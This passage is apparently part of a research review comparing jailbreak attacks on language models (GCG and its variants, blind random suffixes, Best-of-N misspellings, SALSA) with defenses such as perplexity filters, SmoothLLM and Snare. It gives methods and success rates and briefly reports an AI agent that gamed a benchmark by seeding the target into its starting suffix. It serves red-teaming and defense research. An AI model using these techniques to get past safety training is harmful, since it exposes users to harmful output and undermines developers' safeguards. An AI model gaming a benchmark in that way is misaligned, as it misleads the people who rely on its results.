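| JailbreakBench, Llama 2 7B | 6.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

GCG's lead on Qwen2.5 is far too large to be chance, but the blind attack had only one suffix per request, while GCG tested a full batch of candidates in each of its 25 iterations. With the original batch size of 512, that would be 12,800 evaluations. The researchers wanted to check whether an arbitrary suffix is much worse than an optimized one, and the result confirms that it is, but this comparison did not test how thousands of arbitrary suffixes would do.

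Testing one random suffix per request can't show whether more draws would overtake GCG. If every request had a 5.9% chance of success with each new suffix, 12 draws would succeed on about half of the requests and overtake GCG. If the same 19 of the 320 requests succeeded with any suffix and the rest never did, more draws would not raise the success rate.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the second situation is closer to the truth. Before testing attacks on embeddings, the researchers set aside the HarmBench requests that each model obeyed without any attack, 26 for Qwen2.5 and 40 for Llama 2. The blind suffix succeeded on only 19 and 26 requests, respectively, so there is no sign that it helped. The comparison is rough because a model's replies can vary from one run to the next.

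The same control makes GCG's result on Llama 2 less impressive. GCG succeeded on 55 requests, 29 more than the blind suffix but only 15 more than no suffix. GCG's success rate rises slowly on this model, so a run of 25 iterations is short.

On Qwen3-4B, the newest of the three models, neither version of GCG succeeded on more than 5% of requests. The researchers report that the blind suffix was substantially less effective than GCG with predicted gradients on HarmBench. On JailbreakBench, every method had a success rate of zero, so those results can't show whether search is better than blind sampling. Working suffixes may be very rare for this model, or 25 iterations may have been too few to find them.

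#### What the predicted gradient adds

GCG did about as well with predicted gradients as with exact ones. The largest difference, 9 points in favor of the predicted gradient on JailbreakBench, is within the margin of error. Since the researchers changed only how GCG shortlists candidates, its advantage over blind suffixes does not depend on an accurate gradient.

Their attacks on embeddings follow the gradient at each step without checking the loss, so no exact measurement corrects the gradient's errors. On Qwen2.5, going from one step to ten raised the success rate from 24.5% to 72.1% with exact gradients, but only from 11.6% to 18.7% with predicted ones. The researchers think errors build up from step to step. GCG prevents most of this buildup by checking the exact loss.

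Much of GCG's advantage over blind sampling may therefore come from the exact loss. The experiment can't confirm this, because a predicted gradient still contains some information about which tokens help, but the 78% that Sitawarin and colleagues reached with random candidates supports it.

### Random changes to the request

The strongest evidence that an attacker can succeed without feedback comes from altering the request itself. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly scrambled letters, changed capitalization and replaced characters in a request, but left it readable. They sent each altered version and had a classifier judge the reply, stopping when one worked or after 10,000 attempts per request. Each attempt was independent of the others, and the attack needed neither gradients nor probabilities.

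The researchers tested the attack on 159 HarmBench requests at temperature 1 and checked all apparent successes by hand. With 10,000 attempts, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Unmodified requests sent once succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With 100 attempts, the attack succeeded on 50% of requests to GPT-4o, at a total cost of $9, and 41% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

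*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined 17 models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2. Vega, Huang and colleagues report that just 25 random alterations per request made it significantly more likely to get past the safety training.

#### Altered requests and repeated requests

Some of this success comes from asking many times, since a model at temperature 1 gives a different reply each time. Hughes and colleagues measured this effect by sending the unaltered requests 500 times. Sending 500 altered versions instead raised the success rate on three commercial models to between 24% and 68%, 3.5 to 22 times the rate for unaltered requests.

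The attack also worked at a temperature of zero, where replies vary much less. Compared with temperature 1, the drop in success rate ranged from 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus to 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Most successful prompts did not work reliably. When the researchers sent each one another 100 times at temperature 1, the models gave a harmful reply about 30% of the time on average. The rate was 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many successes thus needed both a favorable alteration and a lucky reply. The researchers found no pattern separating the alterations that worked from the rest.

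#### Why this is not evidence about random tokens

A random suffix adds 10 or 20 unrelated tokens after the request without changing it. Random misspellings change the tokens of the request itself, often splitting familiar words into unfamiliar pieces. Unlike a suffix, they can therefore change the model's activations on the request.

The attack may succeed because safety training uses mostly normal spelling, so a model may recognize a harmful request less reliably when the words look odd. A random suffix does not cause this problem. In Arditi and colleagues' experiment, activity along the refusal direction stayed high when random tokens followed the request. Hughes and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that alterations make the model's replies more varied. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

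Best-of-N shows that an attack can succeed without feedback, but it doesn't show that working suffixes are common among uniformly random ones. The formula for blind sampling applies to both misspelled requests and random suffixes, but $p$, the chance that a single sample succeeds, is different for each. For misspelled requests to commercial models of 2024, $p$ was often above one in 10,000.

### Power laws and the hardest requests

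Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate after $N$ attempts followed a power law over much of the range they tested:

$$-\log(\text{ASR})=a\,N^{-b},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. The two published rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, fit this formula with $b\approx0.28$ and $a\approx3.2$. Each tenfold increase in attempts then divides $-\log(\text{ASR})$ by about 1.9. By this formula, the attack would need about 220,000 attempts to reach 90% and 2.9 million to reach 95%.

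The success rate approaches 100% slowly because a single attempt is much more likely to succeed on some requests than on others. For example, requests might fall into four equally large groups, in which one attempt succeeds with a probability of 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and 1/10,000 respectively.

| Attempts | 1/10 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 | 1/10,000 | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
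| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

Within each group, success rises quickly once the number of attempts approaches $1/p$. The average rises by about 24 points with every tenfold increase in attempts because the number of attempts approaches $1/p$ for another group. Hughes and colleagues found that requests that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

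Using the power law, the researchers predicted the success rate after 10,000 attempts on text requests from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to attack. On GPT-4o, the success rate also seemed to rise faster than the power law implied.

#### An exponent that drifts

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that this bend is general and that no fixed power law exists. In Biroli's model, each request has a barrier $E$, and a random alteration gets past it with an average probability of $e^{-E}$. The barriers vary between requests and roughly follow a normal distribution. The share of requests that still fail after $N$ attempts is

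$$1-\text{ASR}(N)\approx\big\langle \exp(-N e^{-E})\big\rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over requests. If the failure rate followed a power law $N^{-\nu}$, the exponent $\nu$ would be constant. In this model, $\nu$ grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of $N$, because a normal distribution contains very few extremely high barriers.

The spread of the barriers matters as much as their average. For Qwen2.5-7B, Biroli estimated a mean barrier of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. An attack on a typical request has a 1.2% chance of success per attempt, but for a request two standard deviations harder, the chance is 0.04% per attempt and about 30% over 1,000 attempts. For Qwen2.5-3B, with a mean of 3.07 and a standard deviation of 0.55, an attack on a request two standard deviations harder than average has a 1.5% chance per attempt and would almost certainly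 succeed within 1,000 attempts.

Biroli tested the model with 400 AdvBench requests on open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of leveling off. When fitted to the first 100 attempts, the model predicted the failure rate at up to 10,000 attempts with a typical error of about 23%. A rival model by Feng and colleagues (2026), which leads to an exact power law, was off by a factor of 1.7 on one language model and 1.9 on the other.

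This is good evidence against a fixed exponent on these models, though it contradicts Hughes and colleagues less than it seems. Their power law describes $-\log(\text{ASR})$, while Biroli's describes the failure rate, and these quantities are nearly equal only when the attack almost always succeeds. At two attempts, most requests still fail, so the failure rate can hardly change and its exponent has to be small.

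Most of Biroli's attempts added random noise to the embeddings rather than changing the text, although a check with misspelled requests gave the same overall pattern. The choice of judge also greatly affects the numbers. In a blind check on Qwen2.5-3B, human reviewers found that only 14% of the replies flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench classifier. The exponent drifted under both judges.

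Biroli also explains an apparent speedup at large budgets that other researchers had reported. In a benchmark with a few hundred requests, the attack eventually succeeds on all but the hardest one, and from then on the curve follows that request's steep exponential decline. This happens later on a larger benchmark, so a sudden steepening may reflect the benchmark's size more than the model.

Biroli's model covers only attacks whose attempts are independent and drawn in the same way each time, which excludes sequential searches like GCG. GCG's chance of success changes as the suffix improves, so neither of these formulas should describe its curve. Howe and colleagues found smooth curves for both kinds of attack, so a straight line on a logarithmic plot is weak evidence of which kind produced it.

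### Dividing a budget between suffixes and replies

An attacker who searches for a suffix can still benefit from sampling multiple replies. Most optimization attacks take only one reply from the final prompt, usually by greedy decoding. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) examines how an attacker should divide compute between improving the prompt and sampling replies to it.

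One optimization step can require up to 100 times as much compute as sampling one additional 256-token reply. The most efficient way to match the harm achieved by ordinary attacks was to sample 100 to 200 replies and run fewer optimization steps, which reduced total compute by up to a factor of 100. At the same total compute, taking more samples more than doubled the measured harm. The best results usually came at or near 500 samples, the largest number tested, so the true optimum may be higher.

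The attack on the model that refuses questions about cake shows why the two methods work well together. The target string had a probability of 0.009 with the initial suffix and 0.09 after one good swap. Greedy decoding would produce a refusal in both cases, but if the attacker samples 100 replies, the chance that at least one begins with the target is 60% before the swap and 99.99% after it. The search therefore only has to make compliance likely enough for sampling to find it.

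Published success rates for GCG therefore understate what an attacker could achieve with the same suffixes. Sampling also changed the study's ranking of models by robustness. A model that only occasionally complies can look safe under greedy decoding but much less safe after 100 replies, while a model that almost never complies is little affected.

### Sampling from what a search has found

*SALSA* (Rajput and colleagues, 2026) combines sampling and search in another way, by training a small neural network to imitate optimized suffixes and then drawing new ones from it. The network is a variational autoencoder, which learns to turn random numbers into examples resembling its training data, in this case 1,686 suffixes that GCG had found on Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. During an attack, it generates suffixes without using the request or receiving feedback from the target model.

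The researchers tested the attack on 100 AdvBench requests and three open models that had not been used to produce its training suffixes. With 100 samples per request, it succeeded on 96% of requests to Llama 2 13B and 100% of those to Vicuna and Mistral. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 45% of requests, compared with 22% for AmpleGCG-Plus, an earlier generator of the same kind, using the same number of samples.

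The table shows how success on Llama 2 13B grew with the number of samples. The last column shows what the blind sampling formula would give if every sample had a 5% chance of success on every request.

| Samples per request | Measured success | Success if $p$ were always 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 35 | 80% | 83% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 75 | 92% | 98% |
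| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The measured rates stay close to the formula up to about 35 samples and then fall below it, as would happen if some requests were harder than average. The one-sample rate of 5% comes from only five successes, so the comparison is approximate. Still, the attack behaves much like independent sampling with a fairly high $p$. A generator that produced a few very reliable suffixes would have succeeded far more than 5% of the time with one sample.

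Rajput and colleagues compare the 96% with 22% for GCG on the same model, but GCG's row lists no comparable sampling budget. With one sample, their method scores 5%. It produces 100 suffixes in 0.041 seconds, while GCG takes 367 seconds to optimize one. The 0.041 seconds excludes the time the target model needs to answer 100 prompts and the GCG runs that produced the training data, though an attacker can spread the time for those runs over many requests.

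It is unclear how much the learned suffixes contribute, because the comparison does not include 100 random suffixes or 100 repetitions of the plain request. Nguyen and colleagues had found that Llama 2 complied at least once with about half of their requests when they repeated each one 100 times without a suffix. Repetition alone could therefore explain part of the 96%, but subtracting one rate from the other would not show how much, because the studies used different models, requests and judges.

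The paper also offers a mathematical reason why imitation should work. If $p_A$ is the distribution of the collected suffixes and $p_\theta$ that of the generator, their average success rates satisfy

$$|\text{Succ}(p_\theta)-\text{Succ}(p_A)|\le \|p_\theta-p_A\|_{\text{TV}} .$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no suffix in common. The inequality is correct, but it is weak here because $p_A$ covers only the 1,686 collected suffixes. A generator that mostly produces new suffixes is at a distance close to 1 from $p_A$, and the bound then allows almost any success rate. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

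SALSA draws suffixes independently and without feedback, but from a distribution that already contains the results of thousands of GCG iterations, so it does not show that random suffixes work. It supports the narrower claim that working suffixes resemble one another enough for a small network to learn where to sample.

### The missing comparison on refusals

None of these studies compares blind suffixes with GCG at the same number of evaluations on requests that a safety-trained model refuses. The classifier experiments used nearly equal budgets but involved no refusals. The blind test on refusals used only one suffix per request, and the attacks with large sampling budgets did not use uniformly random tokens.

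A suitable experiment would use the same requests, models and 20-token suffixes throughout and compare four attacks:

- the plain request, with no suffix
- blind random suffixes
- guided random search
- GCG

Each suffix attack would get 256,000 evaluations per request, GCG's default. The researchers would record the lowest loss found so far after, for instance, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 evaluations. They would include at least one model easy to attack, such as Vicuna, and one on which GCG progresses slowly, such as Llama 2.

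The number of replies should be limited separately from the number of loss measurements. Measuring a suffix's loss takes one run of the model, whereas testing whether the suffix works takes a full reply and a judge. If every suffix from blind sampling were judged but only the last one from GCG was, blind sampling would have far more chances to benefit from a judge's mistake. Each attack should submit the same number of replies, say 100, generated using its lowest-loss suffixes. The plain request would also get 100 replies.

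Running each attack on 100 requests would take roughly 33 hours on one processor. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes for a full GCG run on a 7-billion-parameter model, and measuring the loss of 256,000 random suffixes should take about as long.

Even if no random suffix succeeded, the losses would also show how far random sampling lags behind GCG. If the best of 256,000 random suffixes had a loss that GCG reaches in its first few iterations, almost all of GCG's progress would come from building on earlier improvements. This is likely if losses are roughly normally distributed, because the lowest loss found would then fall very slowly as more suffixes were sampled. To estimate $p$, the researchers would have to judge a reply to every random suffix for at least a few requests. If none of the 256,000 suffixes worked on a request, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer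 than one in 85,000 random suffixes work on it.

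## Where token search stalls, and defenses against it, 2023 to 2026

GCG and guided random search often stop improving before they find a working suffix. There may be no working suffix, or the search may have missed one. Carlini and colleagues told these cases apart in 2023 by giving older optimizers problems with known solutions, but only on GPT-2. Later studies run similar tests of GCG on larger models. A defense that only makes the search stall may fail against a better search.

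### Working suffixes that GCG misses

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model is processing, such as an email. Their hidden instruction was to print one harmless word, so they could check success exactly, without a judge. On Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded in all 50 test cases. After the model was trained with SecAlign, which teaches it to ignore hidden instructions, GCG succeeded in 6% of cases with 500 iterations.

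Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and developers can save copies (checkpoints) along the way. Yang and colleagues first ran GCG on the model as it was before SecAlign, then used the resulting suffix as the starting point for a slightly later checkpoint, and continued in this way up to the finished model. This method, Checkpoint-GCG, succeeded in 88% of cases, compared with 12% for plain GCG, which attacked only the finished model with the same total number of iterations per case.

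At least 44 of the 50 cases therefore had a working suffix, and plain GCG found one in at most six cases. Since the search algorithm was the same, most of the difference came from the starting suffix. In one case the researchers plotted, the probability of success often dropped when the search moved to a later checkpoint, but recovered within a few iterations. When GCG started from exclamation marks on the later checkpoints, the probability stayed near zero. This fits the worked model with partial feedback, in which small changes help only once the search has a good enough suffix.

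Yang and colleagues considered a search stuck when its best loss changed by no more than 0.00001 over 250 iterations, which is 128,000 evaluations at GCG's default batch size. They also tried several published improvements to GCG on the same defended model.

| Change to GCG | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Random starting suffixes, with restarts | 6% |
| Start from copies of the target | 6% |
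| Start from a suffix that worked on another case | 16% |
| Keep a list of the best earlier suffixes | 2% |
| Use a different loss function | 10% |
| Swap several tokens at once | 16% |
| Checkpoint-GCG | 88% |

The runs in the first four rows used 500 iterations per case, and those in the next three used the same number as Checkpoint-GCG. With 50 cases, the difference between 6% and 16% could be chance, but the rate in the last row is far above all the others. Checkpoint-GCG has the advantage of using a developer's checkpoints, which outsiders rarely have. However, it also succeeded in 18 of 20 cases with approximate checkpoints that the researchers computed from released weights alone.

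### Annealing and model size

A standard remedy for local minima is simulated annealing, in which a search sometimes accepts a worse candidate, but less readily as it progresses. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, added it to GCG. Their version, T-GCG, chooses the next suffix at random from the batch, giving candidate $b$ a probability

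$$P(b)\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell_b-\ell_{\min}}{T}\right),$$

where $\ell_b$ is its loss and $\ell_{\min}$ the lowest loss in the batch. The better of their two settings made $T$ equal to 0.005 times the current loss. At a loss of 1, a candidate 0.005 worse than the best is then 37% as likely to win, and one 0.05 worse is only 0.005% as likely. The search therefore stays close to ordinary GCG.

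On Llama 3.2 1B, annealing raised the share of replies without a refusal phrase from 68.7% to 73.6%, a gain of about one standard deviation of the variation between runs. The replies showed no clear change when GPT-4o judged them. Doubling $T$ made the results worse. GCG may have little to gain from annealing because it already accepts a worse suffix whenever none of the tested swaps improves on the current one.

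Tan and colleagues also ran plain GCG on three models, with 20,000 evaluations per run. With GPT-4o as the judge, the attack succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests on Qwen2.5 0.5B, 39.9% on Llama 3.2 1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers suggest that larger models have more complex loss landscapes, which makes deep minima harder to find.

Comparing three models from three companies can't isolate the effect of size, because their safety training differs too. GPT-OSS-20B also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a short compliant opening may have less influence on the final answer. In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, separately optimized suffixes did about equally well on the Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured GCG success rates of 71% on Vicuna 13B, 28% on Qwen2.5 7B and 7% on Llama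 3 8B, so the largest of their models was the easiest to attack. Differences in training seem to matter more than size, although attacking a larger model takes more computation per evaluation.

### A compliant answer to a different question

A search can also reach its target string without getting a harmful answer. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, Tan and colleagues found no refusal phrase in 93.3% of replies, but GPT-4o judged only 62.6% harmful.

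The gap was much wider in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), which tested GCG suffixes that were each optimized on 25 harmful requests. Two larger Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, complied but wrote about unrelated subjects, such as Marvel characters or fitness tips. Their average harmfulness scores were 0.049 and 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, even on the requests used in the optimization. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.286 on those requests and almost the same on new ones.

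One likely reason is that a suffix can make a compliant opening more probable by changing the subject. A target that repeats the request makes this less likely, but the loss still doesn't measure anything after the target. Once the target string has a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105, so further iterations can lower it by at most that amount, and they barely favor suffixes that bring the answer back to the request.

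### The Claudini benchmark

*Claudini* (2026) measures the search separately from refusals and judges by using a benchmark with no harmful requests. The optimizer has to find a 15-token suffix that makes the model produce ten target tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. A solution exists because 15 tokens leave room for the target and a short instruction to repeat it. For Qwen2.5, whose vocabulary has about 152,000 entries, ten random tokens contain about 172 bits of information, and the suffix can hold 258.

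Every method gets the same computing budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per target. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $n$ tokens takes about $2Nn$ operations. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 25 tokens, the budget allows roughly 290,000 evaluations, slightly more than a standard GCG run uses.

The researchers tested 33 published methods. They also ran Optuna, an automatic tuning program, for 100 trials on each of 25 methods to find better settings. The table gives average losses on new targets for some methods. These losses appear to be averages per token, since guessing uniformly from Qwen2.5's vocabulary would give a loss of 11.9 per token.

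| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided random search | 12.03 | 9.82 | 17.45 | 12.74 | 9.62 | 12.33 |
| PEZ | 11.98 | 10.86 | 17.12 | 3.66 | 12.45 | 11.21 |
| AutoPrompt | 11.67 | 7.55 | 13.87 | 6.47 | 6.66 | 9.24 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
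| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Best agent-written method | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

GCG's loss of 7.62 on Qwen2.5 means that a target token typically has a probability of about one in 2,000, so a person could write down a much better solution than the one GCG finds. GCG's loss is lower on the small Gemma model, partly because the same budget allows more evaluations there.

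Guided random search does no better on Qwen2.5 than uniform guessing. The benchmark removes the written prompt, the carried-over suffix and the single-token target that Andriushchenko and colleagues used, leaving only the search. The gradient matters far more here than in the experiment by Sitawarin and colleagues, where random candidates also reached the target for most requests. Their target was a compliant opening, a natural reply that many suffixes can make more likely. The benchmark's target is ten unrelated tokens that have to be specified one by one, so fewer swaps probably help and a shortlist of swaps is more useful.

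#### Later variants of GCG

Researchers have modified nearly every part of GCG since 2023. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists changes to the target, the starting suffix and the position of the added tokens, as well as terms that suppress refusals and generators trained on successful suffixes. Its own method runs several short searches instead of one long one and continues from selected results.

On the Claudini benchmark, tuning GCG's settings lowered its average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, nearly matching the best untuned variant at 3.23. Some published gains over GCG may therefore reflect better settings more than better algorithms. Several variants did worse than plain GCG, including GCG++ at 6.83 and T-GCG at 9.95. A method that does poorly here may still be an effective attack, because the benchmark leaves out features designed specifically for refusals. About half of GCG++'s earlier lead,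 for example, came from one such feature, correcting the target string.

*TROPT* (2026) compares optimizers using compliant targets and about as much computation as one GCG run. The optimizers ranked in much the same order on embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search engines (rank correlation 0.94), so some optimizers seem to be better in general.

#### Methods written by AI agents

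The agent-written method in the table comes from Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The agent could read the code and results of all 33 published methods, and it wrote and tested new optimizers over 100 experiments. On the Qwen2.5 targets used during development, its best optimizer reached a loss of 0.12, compared with 1.41 for the best tuned baseline. On new targets, the figures were 0.27 and 2.24.

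The lead is much smaller across all five models, with an average loss of 1.85 for the agent's method and 2.51 for the best tuned baseline. On Llama 2, the agent's method did worse than even untuned GCG, although 44 of the 100 experiments had used that model. On Gemma 2 2B, the existing method ADC had the lowest loss without any tuning.

The agent made most of its progress by recombining parts of known methods and adjusting settings. Its best method combines two versions of ADC with the way I-GCG, a 2024 variant of GCG, scales gradients. ADC searches over mixtures of tokens and gradually makes them sparser until each position holds a single token. It therefore belongs to the same family as GBDA and PEZ, which failed badly against chat models in 2023. The agent's more original ideas were ways to free the search when it got stuck, such as replacing tokens at random, but these did not produce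 its lowest loss. When the agent started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12.

Another agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found a shortcut within eight attempts. It put the target into the starting suffix, which reduced the loss on new targets to 0.04. The researchers excluded this result because they wanted better optimizers. The result again shows how much the starting point matters, though starting from copies of the target did not help Yang and colleagues against SecAlign.

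With access to the models' weights, agent-written attacks also outperformed published ones against an open safety classifier and models trained to resist prompt injection.

### Perplexity filters and paraphrasing

Some defenses leave the model unchanged and make the attacker's search problem harder. A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds too improbable. It computes the average

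$$\log \text{ppl}(x)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})$$

and compares it with a threshold. If a ten-token question about cake averages 3 and a 20-token suffix averages 9, the whole prompt averages 7. With a 100-token question, the same suffix would bring the average only to 4, so a stricter version of the filter also checks short windows of text.

Jain and colleagues set their perplexity filter's threshold at the highest value for any plain AdvBench request. On five open models, the filter caught at least 99% of prompts with GCG suffixes, and a version that checked ten-token windows caught all of them. The basic version also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed version about 9%, too many for a service that rejects whatever the filter flags.

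A search has to find a suffix that is fluent enough to get past the filter and still effective as an attack. When Jain and colleagues added perplexity to GCG's loss, the success rate quickly fell below that of the plain requests. They expected this conflict to be much easier to overcome with images, where an optimizer has more freedom, and warned that text optimizers might improve. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) report a search that considers only readable candidates and gets past filters more often than other methods.

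In the paraphrasing defense, another model rewords the request, which usually removes the suffix. With ChatGPT as the paraphraser, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as without a suffix. On Guanaco it fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% for plain requests. On Alpaca, which complied with 95% of plain requests, it fell only to 88%. Paraphrasing can remove the effect of a suffix, but it can't make a model refuse requests it would answer without one. It also lowered scores on ordinary instructions by about 10% to 15%.

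A paraphraser can erase the effect of any token swap the search makes. Jain and colleagues showed that an attacker with the paraphraser's weights can still get chosen tokens through it, but they expected this to be much harder without the weights.

Splitting tokens into smaller pieces lowered GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but raised compliance with harmful requests that had no suffix from 6% to 11%. The increase fits one explanation for Best-of-N's success, that safety training works less well on unusual spellings.

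### Random perturbation

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and goes by the majority of the model's replies. If a suffix has a 30% chance of working on each of ten altered copies, it has a 4.7% chance of working on more than half of them. At 80% per copy, that chance is 96.7%. The defense therefore works well against suffixes that depend on exact tokens but poorly against prompts that still work after small changes.

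A search against the defended system also gets a noisier score. To measure a swap's effect reliably, the attacker has to average over many altered copies, which multiplies the number of evaluations.

Du and colleagues compared defenses on the same 100 JailbreakBench requests and three models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B), with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the models. The random search includes a written prompt, and the AutoDAN attack evolves readable prompts. The last column shows results for Du and colleagues' own defense, Snare.

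| Attack | No defense | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Snare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 35 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Guided random search | 85 | 85 | 51 | 5 |
| AutoDAN | 46 | 46 | 38 | 1 |

The perplexity filter and SmoothLLM stop most GCG suffixes. The filter has no effect on the other two attacks, whose prompts consist mostly or entirely of readable text. SmoothLLM's average against random search combines success rates as different as 3% on Llama 3 and 80% on Qwen2.5. Its repeated runs added an average of 39 seconds per request.

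### Training that reshapes the loss

Snare changes the model so that a search moves toward suffixes that don't work or that the defender can recognize. The defender chooses 100 rare tokens as traps. During training, the method takes a random suffix $S$, replaces one of its tokens with a trap to get $S'$, and penalizes the model by

$$\max\big(0,\ \mathcal L(S')-\mathcal L(S)+\gamma\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \max\big(0,\ \eta-\mathcal L(S')\big),$$

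where $\mathcal L$ is the attacker's loss. The left-hand penalty makes a trap look like an improvement of at least $\gamma$. The right-hand one keeps the loss of suffixes with traps above $\eta$. If $\eta$ were 2, for example, a suffix with a trap would give the target string a probability of at most 14%.

Two further terms make the gradient favor trap tokens and make the model give a harmless reply without a refusal phrase when the prompt contains a trap token. An attack that stops at the first reply without a refusal phrase therefore stops too early. AutoDAN, which uses this stopping rule, wrongly reported success on 96% to 100% of requests.

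Du and colleagues report that Snare lowered the average success rate of five attacks from 53% to 1%, but the 1% excludes successes that the defender could trace through trap tokens. The average is 8% when every success is counted, as in the table above. Most of these successes came from one attack designed to transfer between models, which succeeded on 30% of requests. The defender could trace all of that attack's successes, but a traced reply is still harmful unless the system blocks it. Snare causes almost no delay, but it lowered Vicuna's score on a general knowledge test from 54.6% to 50.4% and the other models' scores by less.

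The traps explain only part of the protection. On Qwen2.5, only 20% of GCG's final prompts contained a trap token, and GCG still failed on every request when the researchers barred it from using any. Further refusal training on the same requests does not explain the protection, because it left AutoDAN's success rate on Qwen2.5 at 62%, while Snare reduced it to zero.

The researchers also gave GCG up to 4,000 iterations and full knowledge of the traps. The average loss fell only from 1.19 after 1,000 iterations to 0.95 after 4,000, and no request succeeded. These failures do not prove that the defense is strong, because plain GCG also failed in most cases against SecAlign, even though working suffixes existed. A better test would start the search from suffixes carried through the stages of Snare's training, as in Checkpoint-GCG.

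### Withheld probabilities and adaptive attacks

Withholding output probabilities affects the search more directly than any filter, because it removes the score that guides each step of a sequential search. An attacker can still reuse suffixes found on an open model, but these often fail on other models, as the tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash showed.

Withholding token probabilities does not stop attacks that use the full text of a model's replies. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks adapted to each defense. These included gradient methods, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposes the changes, and a competition with more than 500 people. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most had shown attack success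 rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Nasr and colleagues tested defenses that add instructions to the prompt. Against two of them, a fixed set of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a third, reinforcement learning reached 98% and a gradient method 96%. They checked every success by hand, so errors by an automatic judge can't explain these results. Despite the gradient method's high success rate, they call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text.

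The study shows that low success rates against fixed attacks are weak evidence of security. It does not show that SmoothLLM, the perplexity filter or Snare fails, because the first two are not among the 12 defenses and Snare came later. Du and colleagues went beyond fixed attacks by testing Snare adaptively, but they used only GCG, on one model.

The usefulness of a partial defense depends on the attacker's resources. Jain and colleagues consider a defense valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large resources and ask only whether the defense holds, arguing that a few days of computation on ordinary processors should not count as real protection. SmoothLLM could meet the first standard but fail the second, because it increases the computation needed for each measurement without ruling out a working suffix.

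### Newer models and fluent attacks

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) states that the latest models have better defenses against GCG suffixes, but gives no measurements. The low success rate on GPT-OSS-20B and the failure of short GCG runs on Qwen3-4B are consistent with that claim. However, GCG worked well on Qwen3.5 4B, the newest model that Li and colleagues tested, so the improvement does not extend to every new open model.

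Fluent attacks sometimes do worse than token search on undefended models. In Du and colleagues' tests, AutoDAN beat GCG on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 but did worse on Vicuna. PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, succeeded on 14% of requests to Qwen2.5, 15% to Llama 3 and 21% to Vicuna, and beat GCG only on Llama 3. Attacks in ordinary language have a clearer advantage once a filter is in place. They can also use several turns of conversation, as Crescendo does by starting with harmless questions and gradually escalating. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* cites a success rate above 70% for Crescendo.

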